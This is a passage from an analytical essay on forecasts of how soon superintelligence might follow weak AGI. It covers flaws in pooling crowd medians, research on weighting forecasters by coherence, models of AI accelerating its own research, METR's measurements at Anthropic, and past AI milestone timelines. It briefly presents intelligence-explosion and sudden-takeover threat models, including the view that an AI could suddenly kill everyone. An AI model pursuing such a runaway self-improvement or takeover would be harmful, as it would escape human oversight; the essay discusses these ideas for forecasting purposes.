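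Oddly, forecasters in August 2025 also gave weak AGI a higher chance than strong AGI of not arriving before 2200 (2.3% versus 1.4%). This is logically possible, because a system could pass the harder tests without ever playing the Atari game, but the more likely explanation is that different people answered the two questions.

### How consistent people can produce inconsistent medians

Suppose, for simplicity, that three forecasters treat strong AGI and superintelligence as the same event. One expects weak AGI in 1 year and strong AGI in 10, another expects them in 5 and 6, and the third in 8 and 9. The median forecasts are 5 years for weak AGI and 9 for strong AGI, so the crowd seems to expect a gap of four years. But the individual gaps are 9, 1 and 1 years, with a median of 1. Adding that median gap to the weak-AGI median would put superintelligence at year 6, three years before the median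 for strong AGI, even though all three forecasters expect the two to arrive together.

Strictly speaking, this crowd's forecasts are coherent, because a single probability distribution could produce all of them. If each person's view has a one-third chance of being right, the medians are 5, 9 and 1. Subtracting 5 from 9 doesn't give the median gap, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences.

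Medians of probabilities can violate the rules of probability even when every forecaster follows them. Suppose three people forecast which of three companies will win a race, and each gives a different company 80% and the other two 10% each. Each person's probabilities add up to 100%, but the median for every company is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%.

For dates and quantities, Metaculus pools users' curves into one weighted curve and takes the median of that curve. If the pooling is a plain weighted average, the pooled curve describes what you would get by picking a user at random and believing them. Forecasts on different questions can then genuinely contradict each other only if some users contradict themselves, if the questions have different users, or if users' weights differ between questions.

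The forecasts may contradict each other because different people answered each question. In summer 2025 the weak-AGI question had 1,674 forecasters and the gap question had 320. Even if all 320 had answered both, four out of five weak-AGI forecasters had not forecast the gap. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd et al., 2008) points out that simple averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question, and Metaculus can't count on either. People who seek out a question about superintelligence may well expect a faster takeoff than the average forecaster on the main AGI question.

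Giving newer forecasts more weight further reduces the number of people who have much influence on each combined forecast. Metaculus has numbered the standing forecasts from oldest to newest and given the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. Half of the total weight falls on the newest 55 or so forecasts when there are 1,674 forecasters, and on the newest 23 when there are 320. A published gap of 30 months could therefore depend heavily on a couple of dozen people and shift noticeably if five of them changed their minds.

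A forecast stands until its owner changes or withdraws it, but this formula reduces its weight as newer forecasts arrive, however long that takes. Last year's forecasts therefore soon count for almost nothing on a busy question but can still matter on a quiet one. The gap question went from 283 forecasters in November 2024, according to casens's page, to 357 in autumn 2026, so only 74 people joined in almost two years. If news about AI moves the date questions within weeks and the gap question within months, they will disagree for a while even if everybody eventually updates sensibly. A user who notices the disagreement can't profit from it, and can only correct their own forecasts and perhaps leave a comment.

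Conditional pairs, a format described in Metaculus' *FAQ*, could show how W and D are related. Users give the probability of one event if another happens and again if it doesn't. For example, they could estimate the chance of superintelligence by 2032 if weak AGI arrives by 2028, and the chance if it doesn't. The format accepts only yes-or-no questions, so someone would have to write new ones with fixed deadlines, but the answers would be more informative than any calculation from the existing medians.

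### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

Coherent forecasts can be wrong. For example, someone could be certain that weak AGI will arrive in 2090 and superintelligence exactly a year later without contradicting themselves. Coherence could still be a useful sign of accuracy if people who know a subject well tend to contradict themselves less.

Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, tested giving more weight to people whose answers were consistent with each other. The weighted forecasts were up to 30% better than a simple average. In two of the experiments, 58 psychology students judged statements on 60 topics. For example, they might give the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Armstrong was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. A student who answers 70% for Armstrong,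 40% for Aldrin and 80% for "either" breaks the rules of probability, because the first two should add up to the third.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues later reanalysed these answers in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. At best, weighting by coherence cut the average error by 21.4% compared with equal weights. It worked better when the related statements were far apart than when students saw them one after another. Collins and colleagues suggest that a student who knows who walked on the moon first will be consistent even with an answer from 60 questions ago, while a student who is guessing will not. When the statements are side by side, a student who is guessing can still be consistent by making the answers add up.

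The Metaculus questions resemble the version with statements far apart, since they are on separate pages and users may answer them months apart. But the method works by finding people who already know the answer. The students were asked about facts found in any encyclopedia, while nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive.

Some evidence comes from real forecasts. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* used almost half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 American presidential election. Giving more weight to judges who seemed more credible significantly improved accuracy. According to Collins and colleagues, elite forecasters in a large geopolitical tournament were also more coherent than the other participants. These forecasts covered far shorter periods than the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence.

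Earlier studies by Wright and colleagues found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues attribute this to small samples and a measure of coherence that let opposite errors cancel out. But in their own study, students' coherence on other topics poorly predicted their accuracy on the topic in question. A Metaculus user with coherent forecasts about elections may therefore have no special insight into AI. Someone who knows nothing can also pass a coherence check by answering 50% to both a statement and its opposite.

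AI forecasters are easier to study, because researchers can ask them thousands of linked questions and the models don't remember their previous answers. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten kinds of consistency check on a range of language models. They measured each inconsistency by the profit that an imaginary trader could guarantee by betting against the model. If a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the trader can guarantee a profit of about one cent for each dollar that the market's operator puts up. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini was at least that inconsistent in 58% of the tests that paired an event with its opposite.

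They then compared inconsistency with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a probability forecast. A perfect score is zero, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. One check tests whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both. Violations of this equality correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from Metaculus and Manifold, and at 0.71 on questions based on news articles. This is encouraging here because a forecast of a gap "after weak AGI" is also conditional.

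Other checks were much less informative. For an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set of questions and −0.36 on the second, where the more inconsistent models did slightly better. Paleka and colleagues also caution that they tested few models and that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A model's error rate on college-level MMLU questions, which have nothing to do with forecasting, correlated with its Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, so part of the link between consistency and accuracy may reflect general ability.

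Adjusting a model's forecasts to make them consistent did not reliably make them more accurate when Paleka and colleagues tried it. Their program put several linked questions to a model, adjusted the answers until they fit together, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. The forecasts did become more consistent on the checks that the program used.

Collins and colleagues cite a mathematical result guaranteeing that a standard way of repairing incoherent probabilities improves the accuracy of the linked forecasts as a group. An individual forecast can still get worse. Suppose someone gives an event 60% and its opposite 60%, and the repair changes both to 50%. If the event happens, the total squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.50, but the forecast of the event itself has moved further from the truth.

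The same applies to the Metaculus dates. In summer 2025, forecasters could have removed the tension by moving the weak AGI date later, lengthening the forecast gap between weak and strong AGI, or moving the strong AGI date earlier. Each change implies a different future, and a reader can't tell from coherence alone which is right.

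## Models of AI speeding up AI research

The main argument for a short gap is that AI systems will do AI research and produce better AI, which will then do the next round of research faster. The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early version in 1965, reasoning that a machine that far surpassed people at intellectual work could build machines better than itself, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explosion may not follow, because even fully automated research could slow down if good ideas get harder to find or if the automated researchers have to wait for something else, such as computer chips.

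Good's argument also starts with a machine that far surpasses people. That is close to the end of the period the gap question covers, so we can learn little from the argument about the months after weak AGI. Modern versions start with AI that is about as good at research as people are. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, suggests that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be driving the biggest innovations in AI today. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he imagines a company running thousands or millions of copies of an AI that can do their job.

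All these versions need AI that can do a large part of AI research at a reasonable cost, and passing the weak-AGI tests wouldn't show that a system can do this.

### Sudden or gradual takeoff

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagree about what the world will look like just before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. In 2018, Christiano proposed defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year (quoted by AI Impacts). Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an unprecedented economic upheaval.

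The word "slow" causes some confusion here. In Bostrom's terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano expected about two years, which Bostrom would call moderate. The Metaculus median of 28 months for the gap is also moderate by this definition.

Yudkowsky expects no such build-up. In a reply to Christiano's essay, he wrote that he mainly expects the economy to grow about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. He defended the idea of a threshold in a written discussion with Christiano and Cotra. He argued that a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations is worth almost nothing, and that having 95% of the technology for an artificial bacterium gives you less than 10% of the effect of having one that reproduces. Similarly, AI that can do most of a researcher's job might change little until it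 can do the rest.

Christiano replied that important technologies rarely arrive like this. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was becoming an industry with many investors and fairly steady progress. Nuclear weapons come closest to being an exception, but they still took years and an enormous budget. He conceded that DeepMind's AlphaZero had put computer Go roughly ten years ahead of its earlier trend, but he thought big jumps become rarer as a technology grows more important and more people work on it.

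Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a precise disagreement when Ajeya Cotra, the third participant in their discussion, asked about takeoffs lasting between two hours and two years. Both agreed that an AI capable of a two-year takeoff would come before one capable of a two-hour takeoff. Christiano guessed that the time needed for a takeoff halves each year. At that rate, it would take about 13 years to get from two years (about 17,500 hours) to two hours, so the slower takeoff would be over long before the faster one became possible. Yudkowsky doubted that the gap between the two AIs would be even two years. If it were shorter than that, the faster takeoff could overtake the slower one.

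So far, events look more like Christiano's description, because AI has been helping with AI research for some time without doing it alone. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, thinks this stage deserves more attention. In a review of a risk report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked how much research could accelerate before full automation. None of this refutes Yudkowsky, because AI hasn't reached his threshold yet, and a gradual speed-up before that point is compatible with a jump when AI reaches it.

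### When each improvement comes faster than the last

In a simple model, the return to research determines whether AI research speeds up or slows down once AI does all of it. Let S be software efficiency. If S doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to get the same ability from its models. Let I be all the research anyone has done so far, and suppose that S = I^r. The exponent r is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of I.

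S doubles when I grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does research at a speed proportional to S, it works twice as fast after each doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

The doublings get shorter when r is above 1 and longer when r is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months.

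| Return to research (r) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.4 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 58 months | 214 months |

A modest difference in r can change the result from two years to almost eighteen. At r = 1.2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within about 37 months, which is impossible, so r must fall at some point. The results also depend on the length of the first doubling: if it takes eight months instead of four, every time in the table doubles.

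Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient, but it isn't obvious how much more capable that would make AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number, allows a rough conversion. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of computing power adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If, as they assume, doubling efficiency has the same effect, ten doublings would add 45 points. That is almost three times the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. No one knows whether that is enough for superintelligence, so the table isn't a direct forecast of the gap.

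Davidson used a different starting point in his 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. This is a more natural starting point than the four weak-AGI tests for studying economic change. But his model's results are not forecasts of the Metaculus gap, since nobody knows what share of tasks a system could automate when it passes those tests.

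Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. The evidence on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, makes this plausible but doesn't settle it. Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, the boundary between progress speeding up and slowing down. They assume that software efficiency tripled each year while the staff and computing power used for research also roughly tripled, so each doubling of research effort produced about one doubling of efficiency.

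Other estimates of past progress give quite different values of r. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.5 times a year for the main training stage of the largest models, and another of ten times a year for all stages together. If research effort tripled each year in both cases, r would be about 0.8 using the lower estimate and 2.1 using the higher. Ten doublings would then take almost seven years at the lower r and 13 months at the higher, a range that can support expectations of either a slow or a fast takeoff.

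### Whether a shortage of chips would slow research

In the simple model, research goes twice as fast when AI researchers become twice as productive. Real AI research also needs experiments, which require chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training of its models. A million AI researchers would be much less useful if they all had to wait for the same chips.

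Suppose researchers' work accounts for one third of research effort and computing power for the rest, which roughly matches one estimate of salaries' share of the cost of training models. If the supply of chips stays fixed, doubling the researchers' work multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.78 times as much research as the last, so it takes 1.78 / 1.26, or 1.41 times as long. Ten doublings then take about 25 years instead of 25 months. With these shares, progress accelerates only if r is above 3.

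The example depends on researchers' share of research effort staying at one third. That share could rise if researchers can make up for missing chips, for instance by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones, or fall towards zero if every new idea needs a test of at least a certain size. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which is closer to the truth by looking at how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of chips and researchers. A company that can replace chips with researchers should hire more people when chips become relatively expensive.

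Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The data were poor, and it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If a small model can show whether an idea will work in a large one, more researchers can always find something useful to test. If ideas have to be tested near full scale, each experiment needs more compute as models grow, and extra researchers help much less. The dispute about chips therefore depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones.

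In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, training efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Past gains may therefore have depended on a growing supply of chips. If automated researchers found ten years' worth of new methods in one year, many of those methods might not help until companies had much larger computers. An r calculated from years when both software and computing power were growing would then be too high to apply to a takeoff driven by software alone.

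AI may also run out of easy improvements. Suppose training has two steps that use the same amount of compute, and AI makes one of them need almost none. Overall efficiency nearly doubles, then stops improving until somebody makes the other step more efficient. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can't become more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI research accelerates for a while and then settles down.

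The supply of chips isn't fixed. World computing capacity for AI has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more capacity. This is a separate feedback loop, although building chip factories and power stations takes longer than changing software. In its 2026 investigation of Anthropic, METR found no sign of a shortage of ideas, chips or data serious enough to stop progress over the next twelve months. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work and has little confidence in that conclusion.

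### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strong the feedback loop between AI and AI research already is. Their measure of the loop's strength multiplies three quantities: the return to research, the extra research effort from each additional point on the Epoch index, and the number of points a company gains from more efficient software. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating even when a company adds no more people or chips.

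With r at 1 and Cunningham and colleagues' figure for the effect of efficiency on the index, each additional point would have to increase research effort by about 15% for the feedback to sustain itself. They compared this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the engineers no advantage and Opus 4.8 gave them the full fourfold gain, their productivity rose by about 9% per point over the 16 points between the models. The strength of the loop would then be roughly 0.56. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

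They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains give only 2% to 4% per point, and the feedback would have to be about three and a half to seven times stronger to sustain itself. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam similarly estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger. Whether the loop seems nearly strong enough or far too weak could therefore depend largely on how much you believe engineers' reports about their own productivity.

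Company spending offers another check. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that each point on the index helps research as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If a company spends its money sensibly, total research effort rises by that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. For total effort to rise 15% per point, that share would have to be between half and all of the budget. No company publishes the share, but it may be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

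Another approach is to look at what engineers produce. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents must have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. AI-written code can easily be longer than necessary, and writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

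The best measurement so far came in November from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying internal data from Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

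This is much better evidence than a staff survey, but it has several weaknesses. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster than it was.

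Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it didn't want to help other developers go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify.

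The share of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI is harder to defend than the claim that progress accelerated. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, according to Lorica's summary. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while even if AI is not speeding up research.

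A doubled pace is consistent with the finding that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. If the loop has a strength of one half, each improvement leads to another half as large, then one a quarter as large as the first, and so on. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2. In the long run, such a loop doubles the progress a company gets from hiring people and buying chips. If the company stopped adding people and chips, progress would gradually slow.

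The same doubled pace could also be an early stage of something much faster. A loop with a strength of 0.75 eventually multiplies progress by four, and one with a strength of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Above 1, the sum has no limit. The full effect takes time to build up, so a doubling within one year may mean that the loop is already stronger than 0.5. A single measurement can't show where the pace will level off. The most useful evidence would be a series of measurements at a company whose staff and computing power stayed roughly constant, but no company plans to hold them constant.

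The November figures weakened one of the sceptics' arguments. In September Naam had argued that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress, according to Noahpinion's summary of the debate in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. METR's data included models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, without those models, one could still argue that one model, Claude Mythos, had been a step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Public benchmark scores may therefore reveal an acceleration only months after it begins.

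Naam's point about diminishing returns is better supported. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of it cost more than the last. Zvi, a blogger who expects a fast takeoff, writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. That would require a big change at Anthropic, where researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. McCandlish says METR found that the AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

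### What faster research would mean for the gap

Even if AI research accelerates sharply, AI may improve much faster at some tasks than at others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help make AI software more efficient, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities are enough for AI to speed up its own development, so an AI that keeps getting better at optimising code could do this for years without becoming a good manager or psychotherapist.

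This distinction matters a lot for the gap question, because its superintelligence has to match the best people at everything from cooking to Nobel-level science. A computer can check in seconds whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a patient is getting better or a business decision was wise takes much longer. Automated researchers may not be able to gain that kind of experience any faster than people do. Marcus makes a related objection in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*. He regards faster coding under human control as a real advance, but thinks AGI will need new ideas as well as optimised code.

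The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research won't be much of an obstacle. Noahpinion quotes his argument that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI suddenly became very good, because both reward persistence and offer many easy discoveries that nobody has had time to make. This is a good reason to expect rapid progress on narrow problems, but a weaker reason to expect broad progress unless one of those discoveries is a way for AI to learn new skills from very little experience. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that possibility, so a narrow acceleration could turn into a broad one.

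The feedback also starts before anybody passes the weak-AGI tests. METR was already measuring it at Anthropic while the weak-AGI question was open. If superintelligence is 60 months away regardless of the tests, passing the last test after 10 months leaves a gap of 50 months, while passing it after 40 months leaves a gap of only 20.

The feedback model can therefore support a forecast of a short gap without making the milestone very informative. The share of AI research that AI can do on its own is more useful for predicting what comes next than an Atari score.

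People can also lengthen the gap on purpose, whatever the value of r. If companies ran the whole process at half speed, the ten doublings that take 25 months at r = 1.2 would take 50. A complete pause after weak AGI would extend the gap by the length of the pause. Local opposition can also lengthen the gap by limiting the supply of chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

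On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve AI more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. Amodei made the call during METR's investigation, in which METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of improvement in October was still about twice the earlier pace.

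## What followed earlier AI milestones

The history of AI is a cruder guide to the gap than a model of automated research, but we can look up how long programs took to go from passable to expert at a number of tasks.

### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, measured how long programs took to go from performing like a human beginner to matching or beating the best people at several tasks. For each task, its researchers looked for the year when a program first reached each level.

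Chess has the clearest scale, the Elo rating, which rises when a player wins and falls when they lose. A beginner's rating is about 800. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a program at that level in 1957. In 2006, 49 years later, the program Rybka had a rating of 2902, compared with 2851 for Garry Kasparov, the top-rated human at the time. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that the machine was the stronger player overall.

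AI took about 38 years to cross the range of human performance in English draughts (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*) and more than 30 years in Go (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). In the video game StarCraft, it took about 21 years to reach only a high professional level (Korzekwa, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*). In image recognition, it crossed the human range in three years (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*).

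| Task | Beginner level | Top of the range | What marks the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | A higher rating than any human |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | Six draws with the world champion |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | A win over the top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | A win over a strong professional |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | Fewer errors than a trained person |

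The early dates are uncertain. The 1957 chess rating comes from a graph whose source AI Impacts could not find, and the draughts dates come mostly from Wikipedia articles that contain discrepancies. Still, an error of five years would make little difference to a total of forty years.

ImageNet is the exception, probably partly because of how the ends of its human range were chosen. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photos, and a program gets five guesses at what each one shows. The lower end is 81%, the median score of five people who tried the task. The upper end is the 5.1% error rate of one person who had studied the categories. Hardly anyone practises sorting photos into a thousand categories, so nobody knows how good a talented person could get. In Go, by contrast, the upper end is a professional with many years of training. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that for some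 other tasks, researchers have compared programs only with experts, so the range has no lower end.

The chess ratings also suggest that programs improved at about the same rate before and after they passed the best humans. The top program gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when its rating was 3558. These figures are rough because human and machine ratings come from different pools of games.

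These findings count against Yudkowsky's argument that AI should cross the range of human intelligence very quickly. He thinks the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny on any sensible scale of intelligence, because all human brains have nearly the same design. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* replies that AI took "on the order of decades" to cross the human range in narrow skills. The blog Slate Star Codex called this evidence very convincing overall and looked for ways to reconcile it with Yudkowsky's reasoning. One possibility is that people differ mainly because each of us carries a different set of slightly harmful mutations. Similarly, breaking a random part can make a machine worse, but this doesn't show how hard the machine was to design or would be to improve.

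AI Impacts cautions that its result may not apply broadly, since most of its cases are board games and an AI that improved itself might move much faster. Even so, every climb in the table took longer than the 28 months the Metaculus crowd expects between weak AGI and superintelligence, and each covered only one skill. One point in favour of the crowd's forecast is that a system that passes the weak-AGI tests would start far above beginner level at many things.

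### Benchmarks that fell within months

Recent progress has been much faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems written by professional mathematicians that can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best scores are too close to the maximum to be informative.

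But Epoch changed the problems. In January 2026 it found issues with two Tier 4 problems, including an issue in its own grader, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June it issued a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model gets no credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, so the early scores were probably too low.

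We can roughly limit the size of this effect by supposing that 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had errors and that every error made a correct answer count as wrong. A perfect mathematician would then have scored 58%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would mean it had solved about two thirds of the error-free problems, but the 5% from July 2025 would rise only to about 9%. The corrections could therefore explain a good part of the final jump but very little of the overall rise.

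Leaks are also a concern because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring. GPT-5.4 Pro scored lower on those 28 (25%) than on the 20 that Epoch AI had held back (55%). Epoch AI does not consider the difference statistically significant with so few problems, but cheating would be expected to raise the score on the problems OpenAI had access to.

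AI scores on the ARC Prize puzzles rose at a similar speed. When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, the best systems scored in the low single digits. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, came out the next month. People can solve every game in it, but ARC Prize put the best AI at 0.50% around the release. It put Claude Opus 5 at about 30% in late July, and Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

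Astra also scored 99.9% the same day. This score was higher because the run used a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model, while the second harness used features that OpenAI had designed to help a model manage its working memory. The rise from 0.50% to 99.9% therefore reflects both a better model and better software. The fair comparison is between 0.50% and 62.7%, which is still a remarkable change in under six months.

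A similar problem arose years earlier with StarCraft. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) describes complaints that DeepMind's AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person. Korzekwa thinks these complaints are mostly right. A table that lists only the dates of milestones can leave out disputes like this one about what the machine was allowed to do.

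None of these benchmarks covers the whole range that AI Impacts measured. Most people would score zero on FrontierMath Tier 4, so progress there started above ordinary human ability. On ARC-AGI-3, progress took place below human level, since people solve every task. The 14 months and the six months therefore each cover only part of the range and are not comparable to the 49 years for chess.

An AI system can also score near the top of one test and near the bottom of another. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. Bloom chose the set for interest and difficulty from 652 problems still open in August 2026, so it left out anything AI had already solved. This makes the set harder than a random sample of mathematics, whereas benchmarks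 from earlier years come to look easy. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small increase in a score can reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse.

Benchmark saturation is also common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the sixty benchmarks it studied were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be, according to Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026).

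### From a demonstration to dependable use

One success is enough for a demonstration, but people who rely on a system care more about how often it fails. Self-driving cars are the best-known example of how long it can take to get from a demonstration to a reliable system.

In March 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered a million dollars to any team whose vehicle could drive itself about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered about seven. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a desert course, and in November 2007 six finished a course with mock city streets and traffic. Google started its own project in 2009. In October 2015 one of its cars drove a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else on board. The project became a company, Waymo, which began charging for rides around Phoenix in December 2018, with safety drivers still in the cars.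 It opened driverless rides to the general public around Phoenix in October 2020 and in San Francisco in June 2024.

It took 15 years to get from the first completed desert course to a driverless service that anyone could use, and the service covered part of one metropolitan area. From the ride in Austin, it took five years. Both starting points are defensible, which is a reason to be wary of any claim that some milestone came "only" so many years after another.

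Rare failures caused much of the delay. Roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles of driving in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars have a lower death rate, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death, so a perfect run of 132 miles is almost no evidence that they are safer.

Mistakes do less harm in AI research than in driving. A failed experiment usually wastes some computing time, and the researchers can try again, so the history of self-driving is a poor guide to how soon AI could automate programming. It is a better guide to how soon AI could perform surgery or run a power station, where mistakes can do serious harm and good evidence of safety takes a long time to collect.

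Medical screening shows a milder form of the same delay. Diabetic retinopathy is eye damage that doctors look for in photographs of the retina. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson used average figures for eye specialists, who caught 82% of cases and cleared 95% of healthy eyes. The first program she found, from 1996, caught 88.4% of cases and cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes. In late 2016, Google's system reached 97.5% and 93.4%. Johnson says the improvement took around ten years, although her dates are twenty years apart.

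Matching specialists in a study did not guarantee that a product would match them in a clinic. Retinal Physician, a trade magazine, describes a comparison of seven programs on more than 300,000 images from American veterans. The programs caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders. Long after the headline result, a hospital that bought the weakest program could have missed about half of its patients with the disease.

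### Half the time or four times in five

METR's time horizons measure this difference between succeeding sometimes and succeeding usually. METR gives a model tasks, most of them in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

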